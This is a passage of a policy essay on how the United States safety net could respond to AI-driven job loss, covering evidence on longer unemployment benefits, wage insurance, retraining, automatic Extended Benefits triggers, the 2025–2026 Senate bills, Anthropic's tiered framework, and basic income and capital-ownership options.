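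Some states received extra weeks of benefits because early statistics overstated their unemployment. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis compared them with states that received fewer weeks even though revised data showed their unemployment was at least as high. They concluded in 2019 that the extensions had raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Marcus Hagedorn, Iourii Manovskii and Kurt Mitman found much larger effects. They studied what happened after Congress let the extensions lapse at the end of 2013, comparing neighbouring counties on either side of state borders, where benefits had fallen by different amounts. They concluded that the cut led about two million people to find work in 2014. Christopher Boone and colleagues also compared border counties, using different employment data and statistical methods, and found that the earlier extensions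 had no significant effect on employment. Because these similar designs gave such different answers, the data-error study is more convincing, as it depends less on finding two counties that are alike.

The evidence from Missouri is harder to dismiss. In April 2011 the state abruptly cut the maximum duration of benefits for new claimants from 73 weeks to 57. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas compared people who had claimed just before the change with those who claimed just after. Each week of lost benefits shortened the time without a job by about a quarter of a week, or nearly two days. This is more than Katz and Meyer's estimate of up to one day, even though Missouri's unemployment was high at the time.

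In 2021, 26 states announced that they would end some or all of the temporary federal pandemic benefits early (Congressional Research Service 2022). Kyle Coombs and colleagues used bank data to compare unemployed people in states that withdrew the benefits with similar people in states that kept them. By early August, the share receiving benefits had fallen by 35 percentage points and the share in work had risen by 4.4, or about one new job for every eight people who lost benefits. Average income from benefits fell by $278 a week, while earnings rose by $14. The response was small even though employers had plenty of vacancies that summer, but some people may have needed more than two months to find a job.

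Perez argues that better job matches make up for any extra time out of work. *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo 2024), an International Monetary Fund study of the United States, offers some support, finding that insurance helped workers displaced by automation get better matches. But a large German study found that people with longer benefits took slightly lower-paid jobs, while an Austrian study found that they took slightly higher-paid ones. Longer benefits are worth having mainly for the income they provide.

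### Why scarce jobs weaken the objection

When claimants compete for too few vacancies, paying benefits for longer may hardly reduce total employment. In mid-2009 the United States had more than six unemployed people for every job opening.

Direct evidence comes from Austria, which from 1988 to 1993 let older workers in certain regions draw benefits for about four years, while others got a year or less. Rafael Lalive, Camille Landais and Josef Zweimüller found that unemployed people in the same regions who did not qualify for the longer benefits found jobs faster, apparently because they faced less competition. In Missouri, however, total unemployment fell about as much as the individual responses implied, and Johnston and Mas concluded that people who found work sooner had not pushed others out of jobs.

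A more dependable reason comes from a German study, which suggests that the objection weakens in a slump mainly because more of the money goes to people who can't find work. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender compared workers just above and below the ages at which workers qualified for longer benefits, and repeated the comparison across 20 years of good and bad labour markets. An extra month of benefits delayed people's return to work only slightly less in recessions than in booms. But many more people ran out of benefits in recessions, so an extension reached far more people who would have been unemployed anyway.

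If AI caused a temporary shock, the objection would regain much of its force once employers started hiring again. It would also apply to some extent during a decade of 10% unemployment. Even in 2009, American employers hired more than three million people a month, and an unemployed person in the right place could still find work. Benefits for older workers need particular care, because many of those covered by Austria's four-year benefit used it to retire early.

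If the economy needed little human work, discouraging people from looking for a job would do little harm outside the occupations that still needed staff. *Resilient by Design* therefore proposes two tiers of support. The first extends unemployment benefits and adds retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. The second, for lasting joblessness, is an income guarantee with less emphasis on returning to work.

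### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take another at lower pay. It is meant to get them back to work quickly by paying them after they accept a job, when ordinary benefits would end. For example, a worker who used to earn $1,000 a week and now earns $700 might receive half the difference, or $150.

The most favourable evidence for wage insurance comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a study by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive that persuaded a commentator in Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024). Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000. It covered half of their lost pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Hyman and his co-authors compared workers who lost their jobs shortly before and after turning 50. Those old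 enough to qualify were roughly 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working over the next two years and earned more in total over the next four. The extra taxes and lower benefit payments appear to have covered the programme's cost.

Results elsewhere were weaker. In the 1990s Canada ran a randomised trial that offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by about four percentage points at first, but the effect faded and spending on unemployment benefits barely changed. In 2003 Germany introduced a supplement for unemployed people over 50, but few people used it and evaluators found no clear effect on employment.

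The Canadian trial has the stronger design because it assigned the offer at random, but the American study covers workers more like those whom AI might displace late in their careers. Wage insurance probably helps somewhat when jobs are available but pay less than the old ones, which could be common in a temporary shock. It pays nothing to workers who don't find a job.

### Retraining

The evidence for ordinary government training is weaker than Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* suggests. The plan, from a centrist think tank, calls skills the most powerful defence against technological disruption. In a large American experiment on the main federal job-training programme, local offices randomly assigned jobseekers to different levels of help. After 30 months, people who could get funding for training earned no more than those offered only counselling and help with their job search. Some people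 in the second group found other ways to pay for courses, so the experiment probably understates what training itself can do.

Training for specific jobs does better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that work with employers in a particular industry, such as health care or information technology. Participants' earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. But these programmes select their applicants carefully and depend on employers with vacancies. Training for an occupation would also help very little if AI later became able to do the work.

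In 2018 David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes from many countries. Programmes tended to have larger effects when unemployment was high, which is more encouraging than Sweden's experience in the 1990s. Training typically showed little benefit in the first year and more after two or three. This delay is a problem in the United States because most people's benefits end long before the gains appear, and often before the course ends. The Senate bill's 26 extra weeks for people in retraining would help.

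All these programmes depend on employers eventually needing more workers. Anthropic accepts in its policy framework that retraining, job matching and help with moving may not restore full employment if AI replaces human labour across most of the economy. In that case, Anthropic would support regulation to slow displacement.

### Transition insurance and union-run funds

Robert Litan, an economist at Brookings, has promoted wage insurance for years. Brookings (2016) presented an earlier version, which tied payments to a worker's lost income, as something both parties might support. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026) added details and cost estimates to a newer proposal for workers displaced by AI. Transition insurance could be valuable for people moving between jobs, but its value during sustained unemployment depends mainly on what it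 would pay someone who never finds another job.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that eligibility for a programme only for AI-related job loss would be hard to define and that Congress might fail to renew the programme. Trade Adjustment Assistance had both problems.

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting unions and similar organisations run part of the existing unemployment insurance system. Workers who lost their jobs could choose a union-run fund over the state's, and the state would transfer enough money to that fund to cover their benefits. The fund would also help them retrain and find work. Employers, workers and the federal government would contribute.

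PERI's *Solidarity Insurance* describes the wider reform that Hertel-Fernandez wants. Benefits would replace 60% of pay for at least six months and last longer in downturns. New entrants and independent contractors would also qualify. Employers' average cost might rise from about 0.6% of wages to about 2% in good years. A tax on AI platforms would fund an additional benefit for people displaced by AI.

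Union-run funds could give unemployment insurance an organised group with a reason to defend it, which it now lacks. But the Danish and Swedish funds depend on people joining. When Sweden's government sharply raised membership fees in 2007, hundreds of thousands of people left. In the American version, members could still choose the state fund, so fewer people might lose cover.

A graduate who has never had a job would gain more from the plan's wider eligibility than from its management by unions, and a state could widen eligibility without putting unions in charge. Neither change would help for long if the graduate still had no work when the benefit expired.

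Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits, perhaps in an expanded AmeriCorps (the national service programme) or in work such as the census. This would help people no private employer will hire, as long as the government could find and supervise enough useful work. Some Swedish job schemes of the 1990s partly replaced ordinary employment, but that would matter less if there were few ordinary jobs to replace.

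Another possibility is to keep loosening the rules of unemployment insurance. A reader who commented on The Argument's article argued that this would lead to a universal basic income. If AI had eliminated the jobs, the reader reasoned, the time limit and the requirement to search for work would make no sense. Removing them would still leave out graduates who had never had a job and people who had quit one, so the requirement for past earnings would have to go as well.

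## How can a safety net be built to expand by itself in a crisis?

Congress has usually extended unemployment benefits only after a crisis has begun. An automatic trigger, a rule that starts or ends support when a published statistic crosses a set level, can extend them without a new vote. The United States has had such a trigger since 1970, but it works so poorly that Congress keeps having to pass ad hoc extensions.

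### The Extended Benefits programme

Extended Benefits gives people who have used up their regular unemployment benefits 13 or 20 more weeks at the same weekly rate if unemployment in their state is high enough. Two statistics can trigger the program, according to the Congressional Research Service. The total unemployment rate is the familiar unemployment rate averaged over three months. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming benefits divided by the number of workers in insured jobs.

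| Trigger | Level | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required in every state | Insured rate of 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the past two years | 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate of 6% | None | 13 |
| Optional | Total rate of 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the past two years | 13 |
| Optional | Total rate of 8% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the past two years | 20 |

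The required trigger is very hard to reach. The insured rate leaves out the self-employed, new graduates, people who don't claim, and people who have used up their regular benefits. Only about a quarter of unemployed Americans were receiving benefits in 2026. If that share held in a slump, the insured rate would be roughly a quarter of the total rate, and total unemployment would have to approach 20% before the required trigger switched on. A larger share of the unemployed qualify in a recession, because more of them have been laid off, so the real threshold would be lower. But a state that has adopted none of the optional triggers could still have very high unemployment and no extra weeks of benefits.

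Even the optional triggers start late. Suppose a state's unemployment rate jumps from 4% to 10% in April and stays there. The three-month average is 6% in April and 8% in May. The May figure comes out in the second half of June, and the law then requires a short wait, so the extra weeks of benefits begin in July. Most people who lost their jobs in April won't need the extra weeks until October, but the delay hurts people who lost their jobs the previous autumn, and almost everyone in a state like Florida, where regular benefits can end after 12 weeks.

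The comparison with earlier years can also end the programme too soon. If unemployment rose from 4% to 10% and stayed there for a decade, a state using the total rate would qualify for about two years. In the third year, unemployment would also have been 10% in both comparison years, so the ratio would be 1, below the required 1.1. The extra weeks would stop even though unemployment was still 10%. States faced this problem after the Great Recession, and in December 2010 Congress temporarily let them compare with a third year as well.

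When a state stops qualifying, payments end for everyone at once, including people with weeks left to claim, and the state can't restart them for 13 weeks. Claimants also face stricter conditions than on regular benefits, such as having to accept any job they are capable of doing. CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026) reports on a draft federal rule that would tighten the conditions on regular benefits too, by making claimants do more job searches each week, and people who lose their benefits under rules like these gain little from extra weeks.

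### Why Congress keeps passing emergency extensions

*Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, a 2022 paper by the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Peter Ganong and Jonathan Gruber, gives two reasons why Congress has repeatedly extended unemployment benefits. The Extended Benefits program rarely switches on, partly because states can decline the triggers that are easier to meet, and the 13 or 20 weeks it provides may be too few in a severe recession. Congress has added temporary weeks five times in 40 years, ranging from 6 weeks to 53. The 53 weeks came in the Great Recession, when the maximum reached 99 weeks, including 26 regular weeks and 20 weeks of Extended Benefits.

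States normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, which gives them a financial reason to decline the easier triggers. When the federal government temporarily paid the full cost during the pandemic, 13 states adopted easier triggers, with provisions to drop them once the federal money ended. The Maryland General Assembly considered a similar bill in 2011.

Emergency laws can also lapse at a bad time. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to all unemployment benefits. The supplement expired in late July, and Congress took five months to agree on a $300 replacement. President Trump partly filled the gap with up to $44 billion of disaster relief, which covered six weeks. Gruber told MIT News that this uncertainty about benefits hurts people, and that automatic triggers would remove it for little extra money because Congress extends benefits anyway.

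In their 2022 paper, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested that claim by simulating the weekly work histories of people in each state. They found that common proposals for automatic triggers would have cost almost the same as what Congress actually did. But the emergency extensions of 2001 and 2007–09 targeted help better, adding about as many weeks in total as the triggers would have while concentrating them where jobs were scarcest. A trigger that switches on at the start of a recession gives some of its extra weeks to people who could still find work fairly easily.

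The low cost depends on Congress being as generous in the next crisis as it was before. If a divided Congress would otherwise do nothing, an automatic trigger would cost much more than the alternative but also be much more valuable.

### The 2025 and 2026 bills

In July 2025, Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet introduced the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act*. It would replace most of the Extended Benefits rules with a scale that rises with unemployment. A state could qualify based on the three-month average of its own unemployment rate or the national rate, whichever was higher.

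| Unemployment | Extra weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|
| National rate up 0.5 points from its low of the past year | 13 | 39 |
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

The 0.5-point rule resembles one that the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 for starting stimulus payments early in a recession. If unemployment rose that fast and also reached 5.5%, claimants would get 26 extra weeks of benefits instead of 13. The federal government would pay the whole cost, so states would have no financial reason to withhold them. When a state's unemployment fell, people already receiving the extra weeks could keep claiming them for up to six months.

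The bill's main triggers don't depend on how unemployment compares with earlier years, so they would stay on through a decade of 10% unemployment. But each worker's benefits would still run out after 78 weeks. The bill would raise weekly benefits to 75% of past pay, up to a state maximum, so someone who had earned $1,000 a week could receive $58,500 in all, or about 11% of the pay lost over ten years without work. The triggers would mainly help people whose unemployment lasts one or two years.

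The bill includes a jobseeker's allowance for people without insurance. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office gives the amount as $250 a week for 26 weeks, with more weeks when unemployment is high.

The Senate Democrats' October 2026 bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), succeeds the 2025 bill. It keeps the same structure, adds support for retraining, and would make states meet the new minimum standards by 2028. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that the bill would offer 52 weeks of benefits at 8.5% unemployment, double the usual limit. That figure may cover only the extension, since the 2025 bill would have added 52 weeks to the regular 26.

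The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) lists Bennet, Elizabeth Warren and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer as the bill's co-sponsors, and the National Employment Law Project among its endorsers. In late October the bill was still a draft, with little chance of passing the current Senate. The House version of the 2025 bill had made no progress since its introduction, according to the bill-tracking site congress.wiki (2025). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will then have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. They will also be competing with other proposals, such as Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which focuses more on training and would charge AI companies for the cost.

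### Objections on cost and state control

The finding that automatic triggers cost almost nothing extra applies only to longer-lasting benefits, not to the higher weekly payments in the 2025 bill or the jobseeker's allowance. The allowance would cost the federal government $6.5 billion for every million people who drew it for the full 26 weeks. Longer-lasting benefits may also keep some people out of work for longer, although the effect on total employment is probably modest when jobs are scarce.

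The objection about state control applies mainly to regular benefits, which states design and finance themselves. The 2025 bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and to set its maximum payment at no less than two-thirds of the state's average wage. Florida would have to more than double its shortest limit on weeks of benefits, and Mississippi would have to raise its maximum payment well above $235. If a state refused, its employers would lose a credit against the federal unemployment tax. Their tax could then rise from $42 to $420 a year for each worker, which would leave few states with a real choice.

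Supporters reply that state discretion has left many workers with very little. The National Employment Law Project's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* reports that 55% of recipients in Florida and North Carolina used up their benefits in 2023, a year of low unemployment. That's a strong reason for national standards, but Congress can fix the triggers without settling that dispute first. A shorter bill could reform Extended Benefits, fund them federally and leave regular benefits to the states. It would help less, but it might win a few votes that the full package can't.

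### When people stop looking for work

The main flaw in all these proposals is that they rely on the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose a small economy has 90 people in work and 10 looking for it:

10 ÷ (90 + 10) = 10%

If four of the ten give up looking, the official rate becomes

6 ÷ (90 + 6) = 6.25%

A trigger set at 8.5% unemployment can switch off even if nobody has found a job. Under the 2025 bill, new claimants would get 13 extra weeks of benefits instead of 52 once the three-month average unemployment rate fell below that level.

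Rothstein found that longer benefits keep some people looking for work. When the benefits end, some of those people will give up, which lowers the unemployment rate and makes the extra weeks less likely to return. This discouragement matters more in sustained unemployment than in a short recession, because people have years in which to give up.

The 0.5-point rule, however, can miss slow change. If unemployment rose from 4% by 0.4 points a year, the rule would never switch on. The 5.5% trigger would, after almost four years.

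### Triggers based on other statistics

Employment is the most promising alternative to the unemployment rate. In the small economy, 90 of the 100 people have jobs both before and after the four give up, so a trigger based on employment would stay on. Economists usually look at people aged 25 to 54, because few of them are students or retired. About 80% of this group had jobs before the Great Recession. The unemployment rate had fallen to 5% by late 2015, but employment in this age group was still about 77% and did not return to 80% until 2019.

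An employment trigger would therefore have supported people for several years after the official unemployment rate looked healthy. The recipients would have included people who could not find work, but also some who could have found it. Employment can also fall because more parents choose to stay at home, which is no reason to extend benefits. The age range is another problem, since the clearest evidence of harm from AI so far concerns workers aged 22 to 25.

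Long-term joblessness is a poor trigger for extending benefits because it rises too late, although it does identify the people whom ordinary benefits fail. It counts only people who have been out of work for at least 27 weeks, so workers laid off in a crisis don't appear in it for half a year. The long-term share of unemployment falls at first, because the newly unemployed add to the total. In April 2020, when American unemployment was the highest since the Great Depression, only about 4% of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. The measure also misses anyone who has stopped looking for work. A count of people who use up their benefits would avoid that problem, but it would be high in Florida even in good times because benefits there are so short.

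The labour share would show whether AI was shifting income from workers to owners, even if most people kept their jobs. But official estimates come out quarterly, about two months late, and are revised for years. Profits often fall faster than pay at the start of a recession, so the labour share can rise just as workers are losing their jobs.

| Statistic | Delay | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
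|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 1–3 months | A brief rise without a recession | People who stop looking |
| Employment, ages 25–54 | 1–3 months, longer for small states | More people choosing not to work | Young people who never get a first job |
| Long-term joblessness | At least 6 months | A rising share while total unemployment falls | The start of a crisis |
| Labour share | 2–5 months, plus revisions | High profits in an ordinary boom | Job losses that hurt profits too |

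False alarms happen. In July 2024, national unemployment rose just over 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months, and no recession followed. Under the 2025 bill, every state would have offered 13 extra weeks of benefits while unemployment was only a little above 4%. The expense would have been limited, since only people who had used up their regular benefits would have received the extra weeks.

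Missing a long crisis would be worse than a false alarm of this size, so support should probably be easier to start than to stop. Congress could start the extra weeks when either unemployment is high or employment has fallen sharply, and end them only when both have recovered. That rule would have kept support from being wrongly cut off in the small economy. State employment figures for one age group come from small samples, so the employment test would work better with national data or a longer average.

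The labour share is better suited to slower decisions, such as whether payroll taxes can still finance the system.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework applies the same idea to many policies at once, using the unemployment rate as the main signal for moving from one tier to the next.

| Tier | Unemployment | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and retrain staff |
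| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits with a uniform automatic trigger, and payments to people who have used up benefits or can't find a first job |
| 3 | Above any historical peak | Still longer benefits that move towards the same amount for everyone, and possibly new taxes and universal payments |

Anthropic thinks payments tied to past wages become hard to justify, on grounds of fairness and cost, when people have been out of work for years. Gradually moving to equal payments would also make it easier to include people who have never had a job. For example, a worwho used to earn $1,000 a week might receive $500 a week in the first year and less each year after that, until the payment equalled a graduate's allowance. Germany makes the same change in one step, when unemployment insurance runs out.

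Anthropic expects to phase out some first- and second-tier measures that tie income to employment if conditions move towards the third tier, because such measures could do harm in a lasting change. This caution is important, but the framework applies it inconsistently. Its third tier includes more generous wage insurance, which pays nothing to people without a job.

The third tier also starts too late. In the extreme case of Anthropic's own economic model, the labour share falls steeply, but unemployment reaches only 11.9%, compared with about 25% in the United States in 1933 and 14.8% in April 2020. The framework would therefore treat that economy as being in a severe recession. Anthropic recommends watching other statistics too, but doesn't say at what levels they should change the policy.

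Anthropic sells the technology that might cause the job losses, so it has a financial interest in how governments respond. AI companies would not face the rules it would support to slow displacement until the second tier, when unemployment is around 10%, and the unemployment rate can fall when people give up looking for work. But some of its proposals would be costly or inconvenient for Anthropic, including new taxes and a duty on AI companies to report how customers use their products. Economists with no stake in AI also argue for better triggers.

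### Paying people on time

A trigger changes who is entitled to money, but state agencies still have to pay it. In the week ending 21 March 2020, Americans filed about 3.3 million new claims for unemployment benefits, nearly five times the previous record. Many states ran their programmes on decades-old software that could not handle that many claims.

Congress created three large programmes that month, which eventually paid out $443.6 billion in weekly supplements, $131.8 billion in benefits for gig workers and others without unemployment insurance, and $85.3 billion in extra weeks of benefits for people who had used up their regular ones. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states made their first payments of the supplement an average of 25 days after the law passed, compared with 38 days for gig workers' benefits and 50 days for the extra weeks, which are what an automatic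 trigger would provide.

Old software also limited what Congress could offer. Lawmakers wanted to replace all of an average worker's lost pay, but many states could not calculate a separate supplement for each person, so everyone received the same $600. Ganong, Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could get more from benefits than they had earned. A programme that could adjust the amount for each worker would have cost less and met less opposition.

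States also paid large sums to the wrong people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraud had cost $100–135 billion, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The inspector general put improper payments, which include honest mistakes, at $191 billion or more. Gig workers' benefits were especially vulnerable because at first applicants didn't have to prove their earnings. Extending benefits for existing claimants is safer, since the state has already checked their identity and work history. The jobseeker's allowance would carry more risk, so states would need to set it up and test it before a crisis.

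In 2021 Congress approved $2 billion to prevent fraud, improve access and speed up unemployment payments. The Labor Department used part of the money to help states replace old software and check applicants' identities, but in 2023 Congress took back about half before the department had spent it. Newer software isn't enough by itself, either. Florida replaced its system in 2013, but in April 2020 the website failed so badly that officials handed out paper forms.

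States could find such problems cheaply by rehearsing. Each year, an agency could run a mock 13-week extension on a copy of its claims records, then measure how many people it would have paid correctly within two weeks. The federal government could require this in return for paying for Extended Benefits.

### Statistics that people trust

On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier, the agency had reported weak hiring in July and lowered its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. Revisions are normal because some employers answer the survey late, although these were unusually large. The revisions didn't affect the unemployment rate, which comes from a separate survey of households.

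Automatic triggers would give politicians a stronger motive to interfere with that survey. At the average payment of $492 a week, 13 extra weeks are worth about $6,400 to a claimant. If a million people were about to run out of benefits, a 0.1-point change in the unemployment rate could decide whether the government paid them $6.4 billion. The 2025 bill would require the agency's monthly jobs report to state whether the 0.5-point trigger was on, so its commissioner would in effect announce a spending decision.

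Secretly altering the figures would be hard, because career staff produce them and outside economists can compare them with state unemployment claims and private payroll records. But a president could still weaken the agency, for example by cutting its budget, and the public might stop believing accurate numbers. If half the country thought the unemployment rate was false, a trigger based on it would look like a political decision, and Congress might find it easier to override.

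Neglect is probably a more immediate danger than fraud. The share of households answering the survey fell from about 90% in the early 2010s to below 70% in 2025, which makes the results less reliable, especially for small states. During the government shutdown that autumn, the agency collected no household data for October and never published an unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948.

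The 2025 bill partly allows for such gaps because it uses the latest three months for which figures exist, so the trigger would keep working, but on older data. It would be safer to add a rule that keeps benefits on, once triggered, until new figures show a recovery. People would then keep their payments if a shutdown stopped the survey during mass unemployment.

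## What could replace wages if jobs did not return, and who would pay?

Under the 2025 Senate bill, unemployment benefits would last 78 weeks at most. If the economy needed little human work, most people would need an income that didn't depend on having a job or having recently lost one. A government could pay them regular cash out of taxes, or give them a share of the capital that earned the income. Cash payments can start within weeks, but a share of capital takes decades to build up unless the government takes existing shares from their owners.

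### How each option would pay out

The smallest change would be a flat allowance for people whose unemployment insurance has run out, as in Germany. Without its 26-week limit, the jobseeker's allowance in the 2025 bill would pay $13,000 a year, and paying it to ten million people for a full year would cost $130 billion. The cost is fairly low because only people without work receive the money. But an agency has to keep checking who qualifies, and someone who takes a part-time job may lose as much in benefits as the job pays.

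A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount with no conditions. Paying each of roughly 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or three-fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. The net cost would be smaller because many people would pay some or all of the money back in higher taxes, but Congress would have to pass those taxes.

A negative income tax pays the most to people with no earnings and less to people who earn more:

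payment = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings

Under a negative income tax with a guarantee of $12,000 a year and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone with no earnings receives $12,000, someone earning $10,000 receives $7,000, and payments stop at earnings of $24,000. A basic income of $12,000 combined with a 50% tax on earnings would leave each of them with the same total income. The practical difference is that a negative income tax requires current information about everyone's earnings. Britain's Universal Credit, which works in a similar way but has work requirements, launched in 2013 and took more than a decade to replace the older benefits.

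Capital accounts give each person investments of their own. The United States introduced a small version in 2026, in which the government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money earns 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. An account that paid out $12,000 a year at the same return would need to hold $240,000.

A public wealth fund owns investments on behalf of everyone and can pay part of the return as an equal dividend. Nobody can sell their share or lose it in a bad investment, but politicians can decide to spend the money on something else.

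| Option | Who receives it | Main obstacle to a quick start | Rough time to full payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat allowance | People without work or insurance | Checking identity and eligibility | One to two years |
| Universal basic income | Everyone | Raising the money | Weeks to months |
| Negative income tax | People with low earnings | Current records of everyone's earnings | Several years |
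| Capital accounts | Each account holder | Investments need time to grow | Decades |
| Public wealth fund | Everyone | Acquiring the assets | Decades, or a few years if the government takes shares |

The pandemic showed how quickly universal cash payments can start. Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult on 27 March 2020, and the first deposits arrived about two weeks later because the tax agency already had bank details for many households. The agency later wrote to about nine million people who might have qualified but didn't normally file tax returns. A complete register of people and their bank accounts would be cheap to build now and would speed up any universal payment.

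Capital accounts have to start early and survive for years before anyone benefits. Britain's Child Trust Fund gave most newborns at least £250. A new government ended the scheme for children born from January 2011, more than nine years before the first accounts matured.

### One safety net for temporary job loss and another for lasting scarcity

In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes two programmes because nobody knows whether job losses from AI will be temporary. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, is the extended unemployment insurance with retraining and wage insurance described earlier. The second, the Digital Dividend, would be a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became scarce across the whole economy, the government could raise the dividend until people could rely on it.

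Starting with a small tax and dividend would give the government years of experience in collecting one and paying the other before people needed the money. It would then only have to change the amounts. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, would not begin universal payments until unemployment passed any historical peak.

A small dividend may also be politically weak. Paying every American $100 a year would cost about $34 billion and make little difference to anyone, and programmes that spread their benefits this thinly tend to attract few defenders. The insurance would share the main flaw of Trade Adjustment Assistance if workers had to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI.

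### Owning capital or taxing it

The choice between cash and capital might matter more as AI improved. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals using a simple model of production:

output = F(physical capital, cognitive work)

Physical capital includes computer chips and robots as well as ordinary machines and buildings. People, AI or both can do the cognitive work. The model assumes that capital and cognitive work complement each other, so adding a lot of one helps little without more of the other. It also assumes that the supply of AI grows faster than the supply of human work.

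Under these assumptions, most income goes to whatever is scarce. As long as some essential tasks need people, human work remains a bottleneck and keeps a stable share of national income, even if AI does everything else. Once AI can do every essential task, cognitive work becomes abundant and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. Labour's share then falls towards zero and physical capital's share rises towards 100%. AI software's share also falls towards zero, because software can run on any available chips.

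Growiec and his co-authors therefore favour policies that redistribute the income from physical capital. Universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal stake in the economy's capital, reduces inequality of both ownership and income. A basic income funded by taxes on capital reduces only income inequality, and it has to rise in line with capital income or recipients will fall behind. A tax on AI software, such as a charge per token (the units of text that AI models process), might help at first but would become almost irrelevant in the long run. People must also be prevented from selling their basic capital, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold theirs for very little.

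The model shows the direction of changes but doesn't estimate their size or timing, and it leaves out how people and firms would respond to the policies. Its prediction about software is the least certain. If a few companies kept control of the best AI, they could continue to charge high prices for it, and a tax on software would continue to raise money.

The paper also describes a basic income on its own as neutral for inequality, because adding the same amount to everyone's income doesn't change the variance. This is misleading as a guide to living standards. If one person has $10,000 and another has $100,000, giving each $20,000 cuts the ratio between their incomes from 10 to 4.

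### What cash trials have found

The largest recent American trial randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced employment by about 2 percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. Recipients' other income fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the comparison group, so they kept most of the gain. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement faded by the second.

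Two European trials found no reduction in work. In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they could keep if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, although a separate benefit reform makes that figure hard to interpret. They also reported being more satisfied with their lives, but fewer than a third answered the survey. A German trial paid 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week and reported better mental health.

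The effects were larger in four negative income tax experiments that the United States ran between 1968 and 1982. In a 1985 review of them, Philip Robins found that husbands worked about two weeks less a year, and wives and single mothers about three weeks less. These families lost part of the payment for each dollar they earned, which gave them an extra reason to work less or to hide some of their earnings.

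Overall, a moderate cash payment seems to reduce work slightly and make people somewhat better off. The evidence on wellbeing is more mixed than supporters of basic income often suggest, because the improvement lasted in Germany but faded in the much larger American trial.

### Why a small trial can't show what would happen to a whole economy

Unlike a trial with 1,000 recipients, a national programme would raise taxes, which could change how much people work and invest. A few recipients scattered across two states also can't affect rents or wages, but landlords might raise rents if every tenant in a city received $1,000 a month. Recipients who know the money will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs.

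Researchers can answer some of these questions by studying payments to whole communities. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly began paying every adult in some villages about $22 a month, and planned to continue for 12 years in 44 of them. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no fall in the total amount of work, though many people had moved from paid jobs into their own businesses. Local prices had not risen noticeably. But foreign donors supplied the money, so the trial doesn't show what happens when a country funds the payments through its own taxes.

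Attitudes to work may also change when everyone is eligible. In the 1970s, a Canadian experiment offered a guaranteed income to every family in the small town of Dauphin, Manitoba. David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that labour market participation fell by about 11 percentage points, and attributed nearly 30% of that fall to living in a community where everyone could claim. A trial with scattered recipients would have missed this part of the effect.

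All these trials took place while employers still needed workers. The reduction in work would matter less if jobs were scarce. But the trials are poor evidence about living on a government payment for decades with no prospect of a job, because most recipients had other income or could hope to earn some.

### Alaska's dividend

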